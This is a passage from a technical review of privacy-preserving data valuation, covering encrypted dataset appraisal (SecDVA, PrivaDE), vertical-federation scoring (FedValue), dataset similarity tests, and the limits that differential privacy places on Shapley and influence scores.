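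The matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. The approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that it also works for large pretrained models. Its advantage is that a formula gives the end point of training directly:

$$\Delta\theta = J^{\top}\,(JJ^{\top} + \zeta I)^{-1}\,(Y - f)$$

$Y-f$ is the gap between the correct answers and the model's current outputs, and $\zeta$ is a small constant that has the same effect as stopping training early. For example, with one record, one parameter and $\zeta=0$, if the model outputs 0.5, the correct answer is 0.9 and $J$ is 2, the parameter should change by 2 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.2. The new output is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, the correct answer.

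SecDVA computes this change twice, once for the owner's dataset ($\Delta\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$) and once for the developer's test set ($\Delta\theta_{\mathcal{T}}$). It then measures how much of the second change the first one supplies:

$$\frac{\langle \Delta\theta_{\mathcal{D}},\, \Delta\theta_{\mathcal{T}}\rangle}{\lVert \Delta\theta_{\mathcal{T}}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the target change, based on the test set, is (3, 4). A dataset that would produce exactly this change gets a score of 1, and one that would produce (3, 0) gets 9/25 = 0.36. A change of (4, -3), at right angles to the target, gets 0, and a change in the opposite direction gets a negative score. The final score also accounts for the model's remaining errors on the test set. It is only proportional to the expected gain, so it can rank datasets but doesn't measure how many points of accuracy a dataset will add.

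If the model already predicts every record in a dataset correctly, the score is zero because $Y-f$ is zero. An owner who offers a copy of data the developer has already used would therefore earn little. But two owners who offer the same new data would each get the full score, because SecDVA appraises one dataset at a time.

Computing the matrix $JJ^{\top}$, which compares the gradients of every pair of records, takes the most computation. For 10,000 records, that is about 50 million comparisons of very long lists of numbers. SecDVA instead compares records only within batches of 32. To capture what the batches have in common, it also compares every batch with a random 1% of the dataset, called the landmarks. This reduces the total to about 1.2 million comparisons. In one set of tests, correlations with the reference values were between 0.84 and 0.94 when SecDVA used landmarks and between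 0.68 and 0.80 when it didn't.

### The dealer and the sealed dataset

The owner and the developer carry out this calculation on tagged shares, so either can detect the other's cheating. A dealer, normally the trading platform, prepares the triples and the pairs of keys used for comparisons and table lookups. Each party applies its own key to a number, and the two results are shares of the answer. In a comparison, the answer might be 1 if the number is above a secret threshold and 0 if it is below. The dealer finishes its work before the real inputs arrive, so it learns nothing about them on its own.

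But if it colluded with either side, it could expose the other's inputs, as in the example with $a=9$. Wang and colleagues expect data-trading companies and cloud providers to avoid colluding in order to protect their reputations. Reputation is a weaker guarantee than cryptography, and a platform that takes a commission also has a financial interest in sales.

The tags do not stop an owner from entering one dataset and delivering another. To guard against this, the owner publishes a commitment to the dataset beforehand. The simplest kind is a hash of the data. During the appraisal, the parties recompute the hash from the shares and compare it with the published one. After the sale, the developer can check the delivered data against the same commitment. Unlike the scheme by Tian and colleagues, the commitment does not settle whether payment or delivery comes first.

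Hashing is slow under MPC, so Peng and colleagues offer a faster version that checks only a random sample of the dataset's blocks. Checking 90 blocks gives a 99% chance of detecting changes if the owner has altered 5% of the dataset's blocks, but a change to a single block would probably go undetected.

SecDVA uses a commitment with a simpler structure. The owner subtracts a random mask from the data and publishes the masked data with a commitment to the mask. The owner then proves, in two rounds of messages, that it is using the same mask. Because the data equal the masked data plus the mask, the parties can turn the result into tagged shares with ordinary arithmetic, without computing a hash under MPC. For a 32-megabyte dataset, the check took 2 milliseconds, compared with 119 seconds for the sampled version by Peng and colleagues with a standard hash function. SecDVA's chance of missing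 a swap is about one in a trillion, compared with one in a hundred for the sampled version.

Two systems from 2025 also resist malicious parties, although Wang and colleagues call SecDVA the first of its kind to do so. According to Wang and colleagues, the system by Peng and colleagues assumes that the model is public. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) finishes within 15 minutes after preparation, even for models with millions of parameters. It is this fast because it first shrinks the model, shows the middle part of the model to the data's owner, and scores only a small representative subset of the data. Unlike PrivaDE, SecDVA keeps the whole model hidden and estimates the effect of training.

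### Two hours for one batch

SecDVA took 8,572 seconds, or 2 hours and 23 minutes, to assess a batch of 32 records on ViT-Tiny, with parameter changes computed only in the network's last attention layer. Wang and colleagues describe this as about two hours on a large transformer, but ViT-Tiny is the smallest of the four vision transformers they tried. At that rate, a dataset of 5,000 records would keep the single processor thread they used busy for more than two weeks. They expect parallel computation and graphics processors to reduce the time.

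The network connection may be the bigger obstacle. The calculation exchanged 6,674 gigabytes over a simulated local network running at 10 gigabits per second. Over the 100-megabit-per-second connection that Tian and colleagues assumed, the transfer would take more than six days, so a hospital and a developer in different cities could not appraise even one batch overnight.

High precision accounts for part of the running time. An earlier system, Shark, approximates GeLU, a common transformer function, with an average error of 2.4. That may be accurate enough to choose the most likely label but not to compute gradients. SecDVA's approximation is off by 0.0013. When Wang and colleagues raised Shark to the same precision, SecDVA took 44% as long as Shark to run the network once. The parameter change computed under encryption pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed without it,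 with a cosine similarity of 0.93.

The tests of the scores' quality ran without encryption and compared the ranking of candidate datasets with a reference measure of how well training on one dataset transfers to another. SecDVA's rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94, and the competing methods were much less consistent. On sketches and cartoons, for example, several of them sometimes ranked the datasets nearly backwards. But each test ranked only five or six datasets. With six, a correlation of 0.94 means two neighbours swapped places, and 0.83 allows for only a few such swaps. The tests also did not compare the rankings with the gain a developer would measure after buying the data and training on them.

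### What the score gives away

MPC hides everything except the result, but the result depends on the data and can reveal information about it. In an example from Peng and colleagues, Amazon is deciding whether to buy a list of photography enthusiasts from Instagram and asks how many of its own customers are on it. If Amazon submits only one customer, the answer is 1 or 0 and reveals whether that person is an enthusiast. For Shapley values, Zheng and colleagues concede that no system can prevent all leakage, because the values contain information about the contributors' models and test records.

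Repeated appraisals reveal more than a single one, and Xu and colleagues warn that a strong adversary could in theory reconstruct the data from many scores. In their formula, each score is the owner's gradient multiplied by a list of numbers that the developer supplies, so each appraisal gives the developer one equation. A logistic model with 30 features and a constant has 31 parameters, so a developer that submitted 31 suitable lists could solve for the whole gradient. If the dataset had only one record, the division trick would then recover that record.

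Revealing a single bit slows this down but doesn't prevent it. A developer that moves its threshold after every answer can halve the range of possible scores each time, so ten appraisals narrow the score to about a thousandth of its original range. The owner can limit the number of appraisals or add noise to the scores, which makes them less accurate.

### False data and false test sets

A commitment proves that the data have not changed since the owner sealed them, but not that they were true at the time. An owner who invents patients or copies records before sealing the dataset passes every check in SecDVA, and the parties then correctly compute the value of false data. Wang and colleagues point out that hiding the model and the test set makes it harder to tailor a fake to them, but an owner usually knows roughly what the developer is looking for.

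Some scores even reward labeling errors. One component of PrivaDE's score rises with the model's error on the offered records, on the theory that the model has most to learn from what it gets wrong, but a wrong label also produces a large error. Wong and colleagues assume that the data are authentic and suggest that the original source or a trusted authority could sign them. A signature from a hospital's scanner would show that a scan is real, but not that its diagnosis is right.

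The developer can also enter false inputs. In SecDVA, only the owner commits to anything, so a developer could submit a test set that has little to do with the dataset. The developer could then use the low score, though correctly computed, to bargain down the price. PrivaDE also requires the developer to commit to its model, which prevents it from swapping models later but does not prove that it will ever use the one it committed to.

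## Testing whether datasets fit together before any model is trained

The encrypted appraisals all need a model, or at least a way to predict a model's accuracy. Parties that have not yet agreed to work together may have neither. They can still compare statistics of their data to find out how much information one party's columns contain about another's labels, how similar two datasets are, or whether a single classifier could fit both.

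### What another party's columns add

*Data Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2021) proposes a system, FedValue, for vertical federations. In a vertical federation, one party, such as a bank, holds the labels to predict and some columns, and the others offer more columns about the same people. FedValue scores an offer by its conditional mutual information, which is the average number of bits the new columns reveal about the label once the bank's columns are known.

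Suppose the bank wants to predict loan defaults, and an online shop and a phone company each offer one column about the same eight customers.

| Customer | Income (bank) | Defaulted (bank) | Pays late (shop) | Contract (phone company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | Yes | Basic |
| 2 | Low | Yes | Yes | Basic |
| 3 | Low | No | No | Basic |
| 4 | Low | No | No | Basic |
| 5 | High | No | Yes | Premium |
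| 6 | High | No | No | Premium |
| 7 | High | No | No | Premium |
| 8 | High | No | No | Premium |

All the high-income customers repaid, so income already tells the bank what it needs to know about them. Half of the four low-income customers defaulted, so the bank lacks one bit of information about each of them, or 0.5 bits per customer overall. The shop's column shows which of the four defaulted, so it scores the full 0.5 bits. The phone company's column repeats what income already shows, so it scores zero. If the bank ignored its own data, the phone company's column would score 0.31 bits.

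The calculation needs only counts:

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum N(x_d,x_t,y)\,\log_2\frac{N(x_t)\,N(x_d,x_t,y)}{N(x_d,x_t)\,N(x_t,y)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of customers with the values in brackets, $x_t$ is the bank's column, $x_d$ is the offered column and $y$ is the label. Two customers have a low income, defaulted and pay the shop late. For them the fraction is (4 × 2)/(2 × 2) = 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so each contributes one bit. Customers 3 and 4 also contribute one bit each and the others contribute zero, so the result is 4/8 = 0.5 bits.

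With several parties, FedValue uses this measure as the utility in the Shapley formula and calls the result Shapley-CMI. If a second shop offered an identical column, scoring the shops in sequence would give the first 0.5 bits and the second nothing, while Shapley-CMI would give each 0.25 bits.

Small groups inflate the measure. A column with a different value for every customer, such as a phone number, would also score the full 0.5 bits, because a group of one customer always looks perfectly predictable. An invented column with enough distinct values could therefore score as well as the shop's. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the counts become unreliable when parties have many columns, and suggest that each party first compress its columns into a few.

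### Counting shared customers without naming them

Each count is the size of an overlap between sets of customers, such as the bank's low-income defaulters and the shop's late payers. Private set intersection lets parties find the members their sets have in common without showing the rest. That would disclose too much here, because the shop would learn which of its customers had defaulted. FedValue therefore uses two servers to reveal only the size of the overlap. It assumes that the parties already know which customers they share.

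1. The parties replace each customer's ID with several encrypted IDs, say three, and add the same invented customers to all their sets, say five.
2. A computation server finds the encrypted IDs that appear in every set. It tells the parties how many there are and passes the IDs to a validation server.
3. The validation server knows which encrypted IDs belong together. It checks that each customer in the overlap appears three times and reports its own total.
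4. If the totals agree, the parties divide by three and subtract five. For the low-income defaulters who pay late, the servers report 21, and 21/3 - 5 = 2.

To inflate the count, a computation server would have to guess which encrypted IDs belong to the same person. The invented customers expose a server that falsely reports no overlap, and they hide how common each combination of values is. The two servers must not collude, so Han and colleagues suggest renting them from competing cloud companies.

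A count can still expose a person, as in the Amazon and Instagram example. If only one of the shop's customers has a certain combination of values, the shop can learn from the size of the overlap with the bank's defaulters whether that customer defaulted.

Han and colleagues tested the scores on six open datasets, covering wines, Parkinson's disease, heart scans, breast cancer, music genres and credit. They divided each dataset's columns at random among simulated parties. Nobody knows the true value of a column, so they compared Shapley-CMI with SHAP, a standard measure of how much a trained model relies on each input, averaged over the most accurate of five kinds of model. The correlations were mostly above 0.8. Agreement was weaker for individual models. On the Parkinson's data, the correlation was above 0.8 for boosted decision trees but below 0.6 for a neural network, which was also less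 accurate. These tests show that Shapley-CMI resembles another measure of importance, but not how much accuracy a bank would gain by inviting the highest-scoring party.

The private calculation gave the same scores as a calculation on pooled data. With five data parties holding one yes-or-no column each, it took under ten minutes on a laptop for 10,000 real customers and 90,000 invented ones. The time grows almost exponentially with the number of parties and columns. In *Privacy-Preserving Feature Valuation in Vertical Federated Learning Using Shapley-CMI and PSI Permutation* (2025), Laskurain, Aguirre-Ortuzar and Zurutuza argue that the original method lacked a practical way to compute all the overlaps securely. They built a version in which one server works through the combinations on encrypted groups of IDs, but they report only initial experiments.

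### Choosing the most similar hospital

Hospitals with different patients have no individuals to match, so they have to compare whole datasets. Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, do this with SecureKL. Under secure multi-party computation, two hospitals train a simple classifier to predict which of them a record came from, given the patient's data and outcome. They then average the classifier's confidence, across the first hospital's records, that each record came from that hospital. An average near 0.5 means the classifier can hardly tell the hospitals apart. SecureKL recommends the partner with the lowest average, on the assumption that similar patients help most.

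The test used records from 12 American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Each hospital trained on 1,500 of its own records plus 1,500 from each partner it chose. Fuentes and colleagues measured the gain in AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The model improved at 10 of the 12 hospitals with one partner and at all 12 with two or three. The table compares ways of choosing three partners.

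| Basis for the choice | Data each candidate discloses | Median gain in AUC | Improved all 12 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureKL | None | 0.020 | Yes |
| Same kind of score on a 10% sample | 300 records | 0.0178 | Yes |
| Same kind of score on a 1% sample | 30 records | 0.0165 | No |
| Similar ages | Summary statistics | 0.014 | No |
| Similar gender mix | Summary statistics | 0.012 | No |
| Similar racial mix | Summary statistics | 0.008 | No |

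SecureKL's main advantage is privacy, since a 10% sample led to choices that were almost as good. Some of the improvement probably came from having more records, regardless of who supplied them. The encrypted scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the unencrypted ones, so encryption did little harm. The failures came from the score itself, which predicted the gain so poorly for one hospital that Fuentes and colleagues say picking partners at random might be better.

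### Why similarity is not usefulness

If a hospital offered a near-copy of another's records, SecureKL's classifier could not tell the two datasets apart, so the copy would get an excellent score even though the model would learn almost nothing new from it.

*Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation* (Mohammadi Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar, 2022) measures relevance and diversity separately. In its example, a buyer has photographs of black cats and dogs. More photographs of black cats and dogs would be relevant but add little. Photographs of other things would be diverse but mostly irrelevant, while photographs of cats and dogs of other colours would be both relevant and diverse.

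The buyer finds the directions in which its own data vary most and sends them to the seller, who returns the variance of the seller's data along each. For two directions, with variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2$ for the buyer and $\hat\lambda_1,\hat\lambda_2$ for the seller, the scores are

$$\text{diversity}=\sqrt{\frac{|\lambda_1-\hat\lambda_1|\,|\lambda_2-\hat\lambda_2|}{\max(\lambda_1,\hat\lambda_1)\max(\lambda_2,\hat\lambda_2)}},\qquad \text{relevance}=\sqrt{\frac{\min(\lambda_1,\hat\lambda_1)\min(\lambda_2,\hat\lambda_2)}{\max(\lambda_1,\hat\lambda_1)\max(\lambda_2,\hat\lambda_2)}}$$

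Suppose the buyer's variances are 4 and 1. A seller with a copy of the buyer's data gets a diversity of 0 and a relevance of 1. A seller with variances of 1 and 4 gets a diversity of 0.75 and a relevance of 0.25, and one with variances of 2 and 2 gets 0.5 for both, which Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues think many buyers would want. But because the diversity score multiplies the differences, a seller with variances of 4 and 100 oddly gets a diversity of 0. Its data match the buyer's in one direction, which makes the score 0 however much they differ in the other.

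A seller could also rotate or crop photographs like the buyer's to make them look new. Jahani-Nezhad, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Private, Augmentation-Robust and Task-Agnostic Data Valuation Approach for Data Marketplace*, therefore use a neural network trained to produce nearly the same description for a photograph and its altered versions. Each seller sends a noisy summary of these descriptions, and the buyer computes its distance from a summary of the buyer's own data. The buyer can prefer a short distance to strengthen what it has, or a long one to cover something new, though a long distance could also mean the data are irrelevant. Haghifam and colleagues note that this design protects the sellers' data but gives the buyer no matching guarantee.

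When two owners compete to sell correlated datasets, a buyer who already has one will pay little for the other, so each owner has a reason to sell first and at a low price. *Semi-Private Computation of Data Similarity with Applications to Data Valuation and Pricing* (Christensen, Pandey and Popovski, 2022) describes how two owners can compute their correlation privately, then decide whether to sell together and share the payment. Each owner rounds its values, and the owners multiply the rounded values using secret sharing. To get an exact result, they also show each other the rounding errors. This is dangerous for yes-or-no data such as a diagnosis, because two possible values produce at most two different rounding errors, which can reveal which patients have the same diagnosis. An owner who knows that the other's data have this form can usually work out all the values. A second version keeps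 the rounding errors private and returns an approximate correlation.

Similar datasets can also contradict each other. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of patients and each labels half of them ill, one when a blood marker is high and the other when it is low. The averages of the marker and of the labels are the same at both hospitals. Because SecureKL's classifier is linear, it can't distinguish the two datasets, so the hospitals are scored as ideal partners even though no single cutoff fits both sets of labels.

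### Can one classifier fit both datasets?

In November 2026, Haghifam and colleagues published a test for such contradictions. Their examples include two companies that want to build a spam filter together, one of which labels all unsolicited promotions as spam and the other only fraudulent messages. The parties first agree on a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$. The number of conflicts is the number of mistakes that the best classifier in the family makes on the pooled records:

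$$\mathrm{opt}_{\mathcal H}(S_A,S_B)=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in S_A\cup S_B}\mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\}$$

If there are no conflicts, the test must output "Match" with at least 90% probability. If there are $t$ or more, it must output "Far" with at least 90% probability. For any number in between, either output is allowed. A good test has a small $t$, so it detects even a few conflicts. Differential privacy must protect both parties' records in every message they exchange and in the test's output.

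A trusted intermediary could count the conflicts and add noise. Replacing one record changes the count by at most one, so the noise only needs to be proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$, four conflicts are enough to meet the 90% requirement.

Without an intermediary, the number depends on the classifiers and on $m$, the number of possible data points. The table leaves out constants and minor factors.

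| Test | Classifiers | Conflicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | Any family | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Two parties, several rounds of messages | One cutoff on one measurement | $(\log\log m)/\varepsilon$ |
| Two parties, one message | One cutoff on one measurement | $(\log m)/\varepsilon$ |
| Two parties, several rounds of messages | Halfspaces with $d$ features | Between $d\log(m/d)/\varepsilon$ and $d^3(\log m)/\varepsilon$ |

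A halfspace is a classifier with a flat boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features. The lower bound for halfspaces applies to certain sets of possible data points, when there are enough features and records and $\varepsilon$ is small.

### What the parties gain from talking back and forth

The intermediary reveals only a noisy total. Without an intermediary, two parties must work out the answer from each other's messages, and useful messages reveal something about the data. Suppose clinic A holds $t$ negative records with the same marker value, and clinic B holds $t$ positive records with another value. One cutoff fits both if A's value is lower, so the test must determine whose value is larger. Any reliable method reveals at least about $\log\log m$ bits about the two values. Differential privacy limits what $t$ records can reveal to about $\varepsilon t$ bits, so the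 test needs at least about $(\log\log m)/\varepsilon$ conflicts.

If A may send only one message, it can privately choose a value near the middle of its records, and B can check whether its own records lie above or below that value. The error from choosing privately among $m$ candidates grows with $\log m$.

With several rounds, the clinics can instead search for the first binary digit in which their values differ. Suppose A's value is 10110010 and B's is 10111001. The clinics compare the first four digits, which match, then the first six, which don't, and then the first five, which don't either. The values therefore first differ in the fifth digit, where A has a 0 and B has a 1, so A's value is lower. This search took three comparisons for eight digits and would take four for 16 digits, which are enough for 65,536 values. The comparisons must together meet one privacy guarantee, so making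 fewer of them means adding less noise to each. The real protocol compares blocks of records because noise would hide a single record.

The advantage is asymptotic in $m$ and not yet practical. With $\varepsilon=1$, 16-digit values and the constants in the published algorithm, the guarantee for the interactive protocol starts at roughly 100,000 conflicts, whereas the one-message method needs about 120. A tighter analysis would probably lower the 100,000 figure.

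Haghifam and colleagues show that testing halfspaces can't be reduced to comparing two values, because such a test can also decide a harder problem whose answer depends on about $d$ numbers from each party and reveals far more about them. Their protocol starts from a public list of all classifiers that differ on the possible data points. In each round, a party can propose keeping a part of the list that includes every classifier that works well on its own data. If the datasets conflict, the list shrinks by at least a quarter each round until it is empty. This can take about $d\log m$ rounds, and each round uses up some of the privacy budget. For 30 features of 16 binary digits each, $d^3\log m$ is around ten million, which is more records than most hospitals have. A simpler protocol for smaller datasets has each party release synthetic data once, but the number of conflicts it needs grows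 with the size of the datasets.

These limits apply to privacy that holds against unlimited computing power. If the parties accept ordinary cryptographic assumptions, they can run the intermediary's calculation under secure multi-party computation and get back to about $1/\varepsilon$ conflicts. But they would then have to find the best classifier under encryption, which means doing the slow encrypted training that the appraisal systems avoid.

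### A match can still be worthless

The test measures whether datasets are compatible, not how much the parties would gain by combining them. If one party holds an exact copy of the other's data, and a classifier fits the original perfectly, there are no conflicts, but combining the data would add nothing. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so a federation that planned to train one would nearly always get a match.

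A "Far" answer doesn't rule out a gain either. A thousand conflicts among a million records may have little effect, and the parties might remove them by agreeing on labels or choosing a more flexible classifier.

If both datasets are large random samples, a match implies that some shared classifier would make few mistakes on new cases drawn equally from the two populations. To estimate the gain from collaborating, the parties would also need to know how well each could do alone. The screening clinic and the diagnostic centre already know that neither can train a useful classifier alone, so a match is strong evidence that collaboration would help them. Two hospitals that already have good models would learn from a match only that their labels do not conflict.

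## Releasing scores under differential privacy

The test for conflicting datasets works under differential privacy (DP) because replacing one record changes the number of conflicts by at most one. Valuation scores usually have no such limit. A valuation method measures how much a model depends on a record, but DP limits how much any released number may depend on that record. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reviews the main families of valuation methods and calls this tension "potentially a structural contradiction".

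### What a score gives away

A record is worth less if the dataset already contains others like it, so its score reveals information about those others. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose an attacker has a copy of a patient's record and wants to know whether a hospital's dataset contains it. The attacker submits the copy as a new contribution and asks for its score, which tends to be lower if the record is already in the dataset. To judge what counts as low, the attacker scores the copy beforehand in simulated datasets with and without the patient's record.

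On nine tabular datasets, the attack rated a random member above a random non-member with a probability between 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and 0.77. Wang and colleagues present the attack as a proof of concept and expect that better ones exist. Owners who pool their scores can also infer more than any of them could alone.

Scores can expose the test data too. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who use a small private dataset to pick useful images from a public collection and then release their scores. One method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. An attacker with a list of candidate private images can often work out which one produced a given score. Another method averages over all the private images, which hides each of them better, but the attacker still gets one equation per public image about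 which candidates are in the private set.

In a test with 1,000 private images, the attacker identified 98.4% of the members from the closest-image scores and 100% from the averages, while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. With DP noise at $\varepsilon=100$, which is usually considered very weak protection, these rates fell to 5.4% and 33.2%. At $\varepsilon=10$ they were 1.1% and 1.7%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Even without noise, a standard attack on the averaged scores did hardly better than guessing, so one attack's failure is weak evidence that scores are safe.

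A federation whose test set contains real patients faces the same risk. Many scores multiply a record's gradient by the gradient on the test data, so an owner who knows the record's gradient learns something about the test gradient. Fu and colleagues list protecting both the records and the test data at once as an open problem.

### One score per owner, or all scores for everyone

A server can publish the whole list of scores or tell each owner only its own. An owner already knows its own record, so a score sent privately to that owner needs to protect only everyone else's data and can depend on the owner's record without limit. A published list must limit what each score reveals about every record, including the record it measures, so a guarantee for private messages is not enough. If the server adds fresh noise to each score, the privacy loss also accumulates. By the simplest accounting,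 publishing 1,000 scores at a total of $\varepsilon=1$ leaves 0.001 for each, which requires 1,000 times as much noise per score as releasing a single score with the full budget.

It also matters whether the guarantee covers one record or a contributor's whole dataset. In the three-hospital example, A's Shapley value is 4.17 points, but it would be 6.5 without B. To hide B's presence from A at $\varepsilon=1$, the server would have to add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.3 points, which would make A's score almost useless. But hospitals in a small federation usually know who the other members are, so the guarantee needs to protect their patients instead.

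### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a record without retraining the model. It has the same form as the one-step appraisal by Xu and colleagues. It divides the gradient by the curvature of the error, which is a problem when the curvature is small. A record whose gradient is 0.1 shifts a parameter by 0.05 if the curvature is 2, but by 100 if the curvature is 0.001.

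Such flat directions are common in neural networks. In a small network that Fu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, most curvatures were between -0.01 and 0.01. Most influence scores were around 0.00001 in size, while a few reached about 10. DP noise has to be large enough to hide the few large scores, but a ranking depends on small differences among the rest.

Developers often add a small constant, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, to every curvature to keep the calculation stable. If no curvature is negative, this limits the amplification to between 10 and 1,000 times, which is too loose to help. If some curvatures are negative, as in the digits network, there may be no limit. Clipping guarantees a limit, but a low limit makes the influential records look alike, while a high limit requires so much noise that it obscures the scores of ordinary records. Even with aggressive clipping,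 the estimated sensitivity was larger than the average score.

### Shapley values of single records

A Shapley value averages a record's gains over many coalitions, but this reduces sensitivity much less than averaging does in an ordinary mean, where each record affects only one term. Every other record belongs to the coalition in half of all orders of arrival. If the server clips each gain to between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, changing one other record can move half of the terms by up to $2\gamma$ each. The average can therefore move by $\gamma$, which is also the largest possible score.

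Including each record in fewer coalitions lowers the sensitivity but makes the scores less accurate. Small coalitions are a particular problem because adding one example can greatly change a model trained on only a few.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect on a small dataset of handwritten digits. They estimated every record's Shapley value, flipped one label, estimated the values again and noted the largest change in any score. The table gives that change as a multiple of the average size of a score. The last column is the change multiplied by $\sqrt2$, which gives the standard deviation of the Laplace noise that one score would need at $\varepsilon=1$.

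| How the coalitions were sampled | Largest change | Noise at $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| At random, 5,000 samples | Over 100 | Over 141 |
| Random sizes, then random members | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| One fixed size | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Random orders of arrival | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Random orders, stopping early | 4.7 | 6.6 |

With random orders, the usual choice, the noise on one score is about 6.5 times the average score. If the server added this noise separately to two records' scores, a record worth twice the average would score below an average one about 45% of the time. Sampling coalitions of one fixed size needs less noise, but the result is no longer the Shapley value, which averages over coalitions of all sizes.

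These figures are rough. Some of the change, especially in the first row, probably comes from randomness in sampling and training rather than from the flipped label. On the other hand, DP has to cover the worst case over all possible datasets, and flipping one label in one dataset is unlikely to produce it.

### Scores from an already private training run

Some methods score a record by following the model through training. TracIn, the simplest, measures how well the record's gradient aligns with a test example's gradient at each step and adds up the results. If the developer clips the gradients and adds noise during training, the whole sequence of models satisfies DP, and anything computed from that sequence keeps the same guarantee. An owner can therefore combine the sequence with their own record and a public test example to get a score without any further privacy loss for the other owners.

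In-run Data Shapley is a related method whose second-order version also accounts for how the records in a batch interact. It normally uses the batch's raw gradients, which would break the differential privacy guarantee. Fu and colleagues replace them with the noisy update that the developer applied. Methods that need the curvature of the training data can't be made private this way, because they need the raw records again.

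To test how the noise affects the scores, they trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. For each test image in a sample, they listed the 100 training images with the highest scores and compared that list with one from a model trained with clipping but no noise.

| Privacy of training | Shared images among the top 100, TracIn | Shared images among the top 100, second-order method |
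|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=68$ | 52% | 39% |
| $\varepsilon=7$ | 46% | 41% |
| $\varepsilon=4$ | 47% | 41% |

About half the top-ranked images changed even under very weak privacy, and stronger privacy made little further difference. Some of the change may therefore come from the training run taking a different path, regardless of how much noise was added. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are sensitive to the path and to training settings. Comparing two runs without noise would show how much of the change is due to privacy.

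Detecting mislabelled data was much easier. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, scores from the private models detected them almost as well as scores from ordinary training. A wrong label usually produces a large error that remains visible despite the noise, while the 100th and 101st most useful photographs may differ very little. These private scores could help an owner clean its data but would be a poor basis for paying by rank.

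The guarantee doesn't extend to publishing everyone's scores, since each score also depends on the raw record it measures. The developer must also count every intermediate model as released, so it cannot use newer privacy accounting methods that allow less noise when only the final model is released.

### Sensitivity bounded by design

Some methods avoid the problem by choosing a utility that no single record can change much. Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, use the fact that, for some kinds of model, a record's gain shrinks as the coalition grows. If a record can add at most $c/k$ to a coalition of $k$ records, the large coalitions need little checking. To keep the error below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\beta$ in a dataset of $n$ records, their method samples about

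$$m_k = \frac{c^2}{2\alpha^2k^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\beta}$$

coalitions of size $k$. It samples a hundredth as many coalitions of ten records as of one. In a large dataset, most records are then never used to score a given record, which reduces the noise needed to protect them. The server adds Laplace noise to the result and gives it to the owner. The guarantee covers the other records but not the one being scored.

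With $\varepsilon=1$ and 100 records, the average rank correlation between private and non-private scores was 0.61 on census data and 0.89 on diabetes data. Both tests used regularised logistic regression, for which the $c/k$ limit holds. Watson and colleagues say their guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Fu and colleagues say the method is only about as accurate as the crude random sampling in the first row of the Shapley table.

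Wang and colleagues change the model instead. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a case by a vote among the $K$ most similar training records, and the exact Shapley values for it are quick to compute. But a new record can push another out of the top $K$, so the scores are sensitive to individual records. With two classes and one test case, adding a single neighbour can cut a record's score from 0.5 to 0.25. By comparison, the average score among 1,000 records is at most 0.0005.

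Their threshold version lets every record within a fixed distance of the test case vote. A record's score then depends on its own position and label and on only three facts about the rest of the dataset:

- how many records there are
- how many are within the distance
- how many of those have the same label as the test case

Adding one record changes each count by at most one, so the three together move by at most $\sqrt{1+1+1}=\sqrt3$. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the standard formula gives each count Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5. If 300 of 400 nearby records have the right label, the noise changes the estimated share of 75% by roughly two points. A larger test set needs more noise because every test case has its own counts.

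The server adds noise to the counts once and calculates everyone's score from the same noisy counts. Owners who compare scores therefore learn nothing beyond those counts, and the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of owners. The next table shows how well the scores identified mislabelled records when 10% of the labels were wrong. Each value is the probability that a random mislabelled record scores below a random correctly labelled one.

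| Dataset | Threshold version, no noise | Threshold version, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Ordinary version, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Ordinary version on random subsamples, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2dPlanes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Phoneme | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| CPU | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Strong privacy made the ordinary scores useless but barely affected the threshold scores. When Wang and colleagues tried the duplicate-record attack on the noisy scores, its success dropped to about the level of guessing.

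However, these scores measure what a record is worth to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may differ from its worth to the developer's neural network. For photographs and text, the server also needs a public model that turns each item into a list of numbers, so that it can measure distances. Hospitals also have to trust the server with their raw data, though secure aggregation could probably remove that requirement, since counts from different hospitals add up. Wang and colleagues leave combining their method with secure multi-party computation to future work.

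### When contributors add the noise themselves

Without a trusted server, each contributor has to add noise to its gradients before sending them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data value estimation on private gradients*, found that taking more samples can then make Shapley estimates worse. Averaging over $k$ orders of arrival requires each contributor to send $k$ gradients, and to keep the same total $\varepsilon$, the variance of the noise in each gradient must grow in proportion to $k$. Noise affects the model's error roughly through its square, so the variance of each measured gain grows with $k^2$. Averaging $k$ gains divides this variance by $k$, so the variance of the final estimate still grows with $k$.

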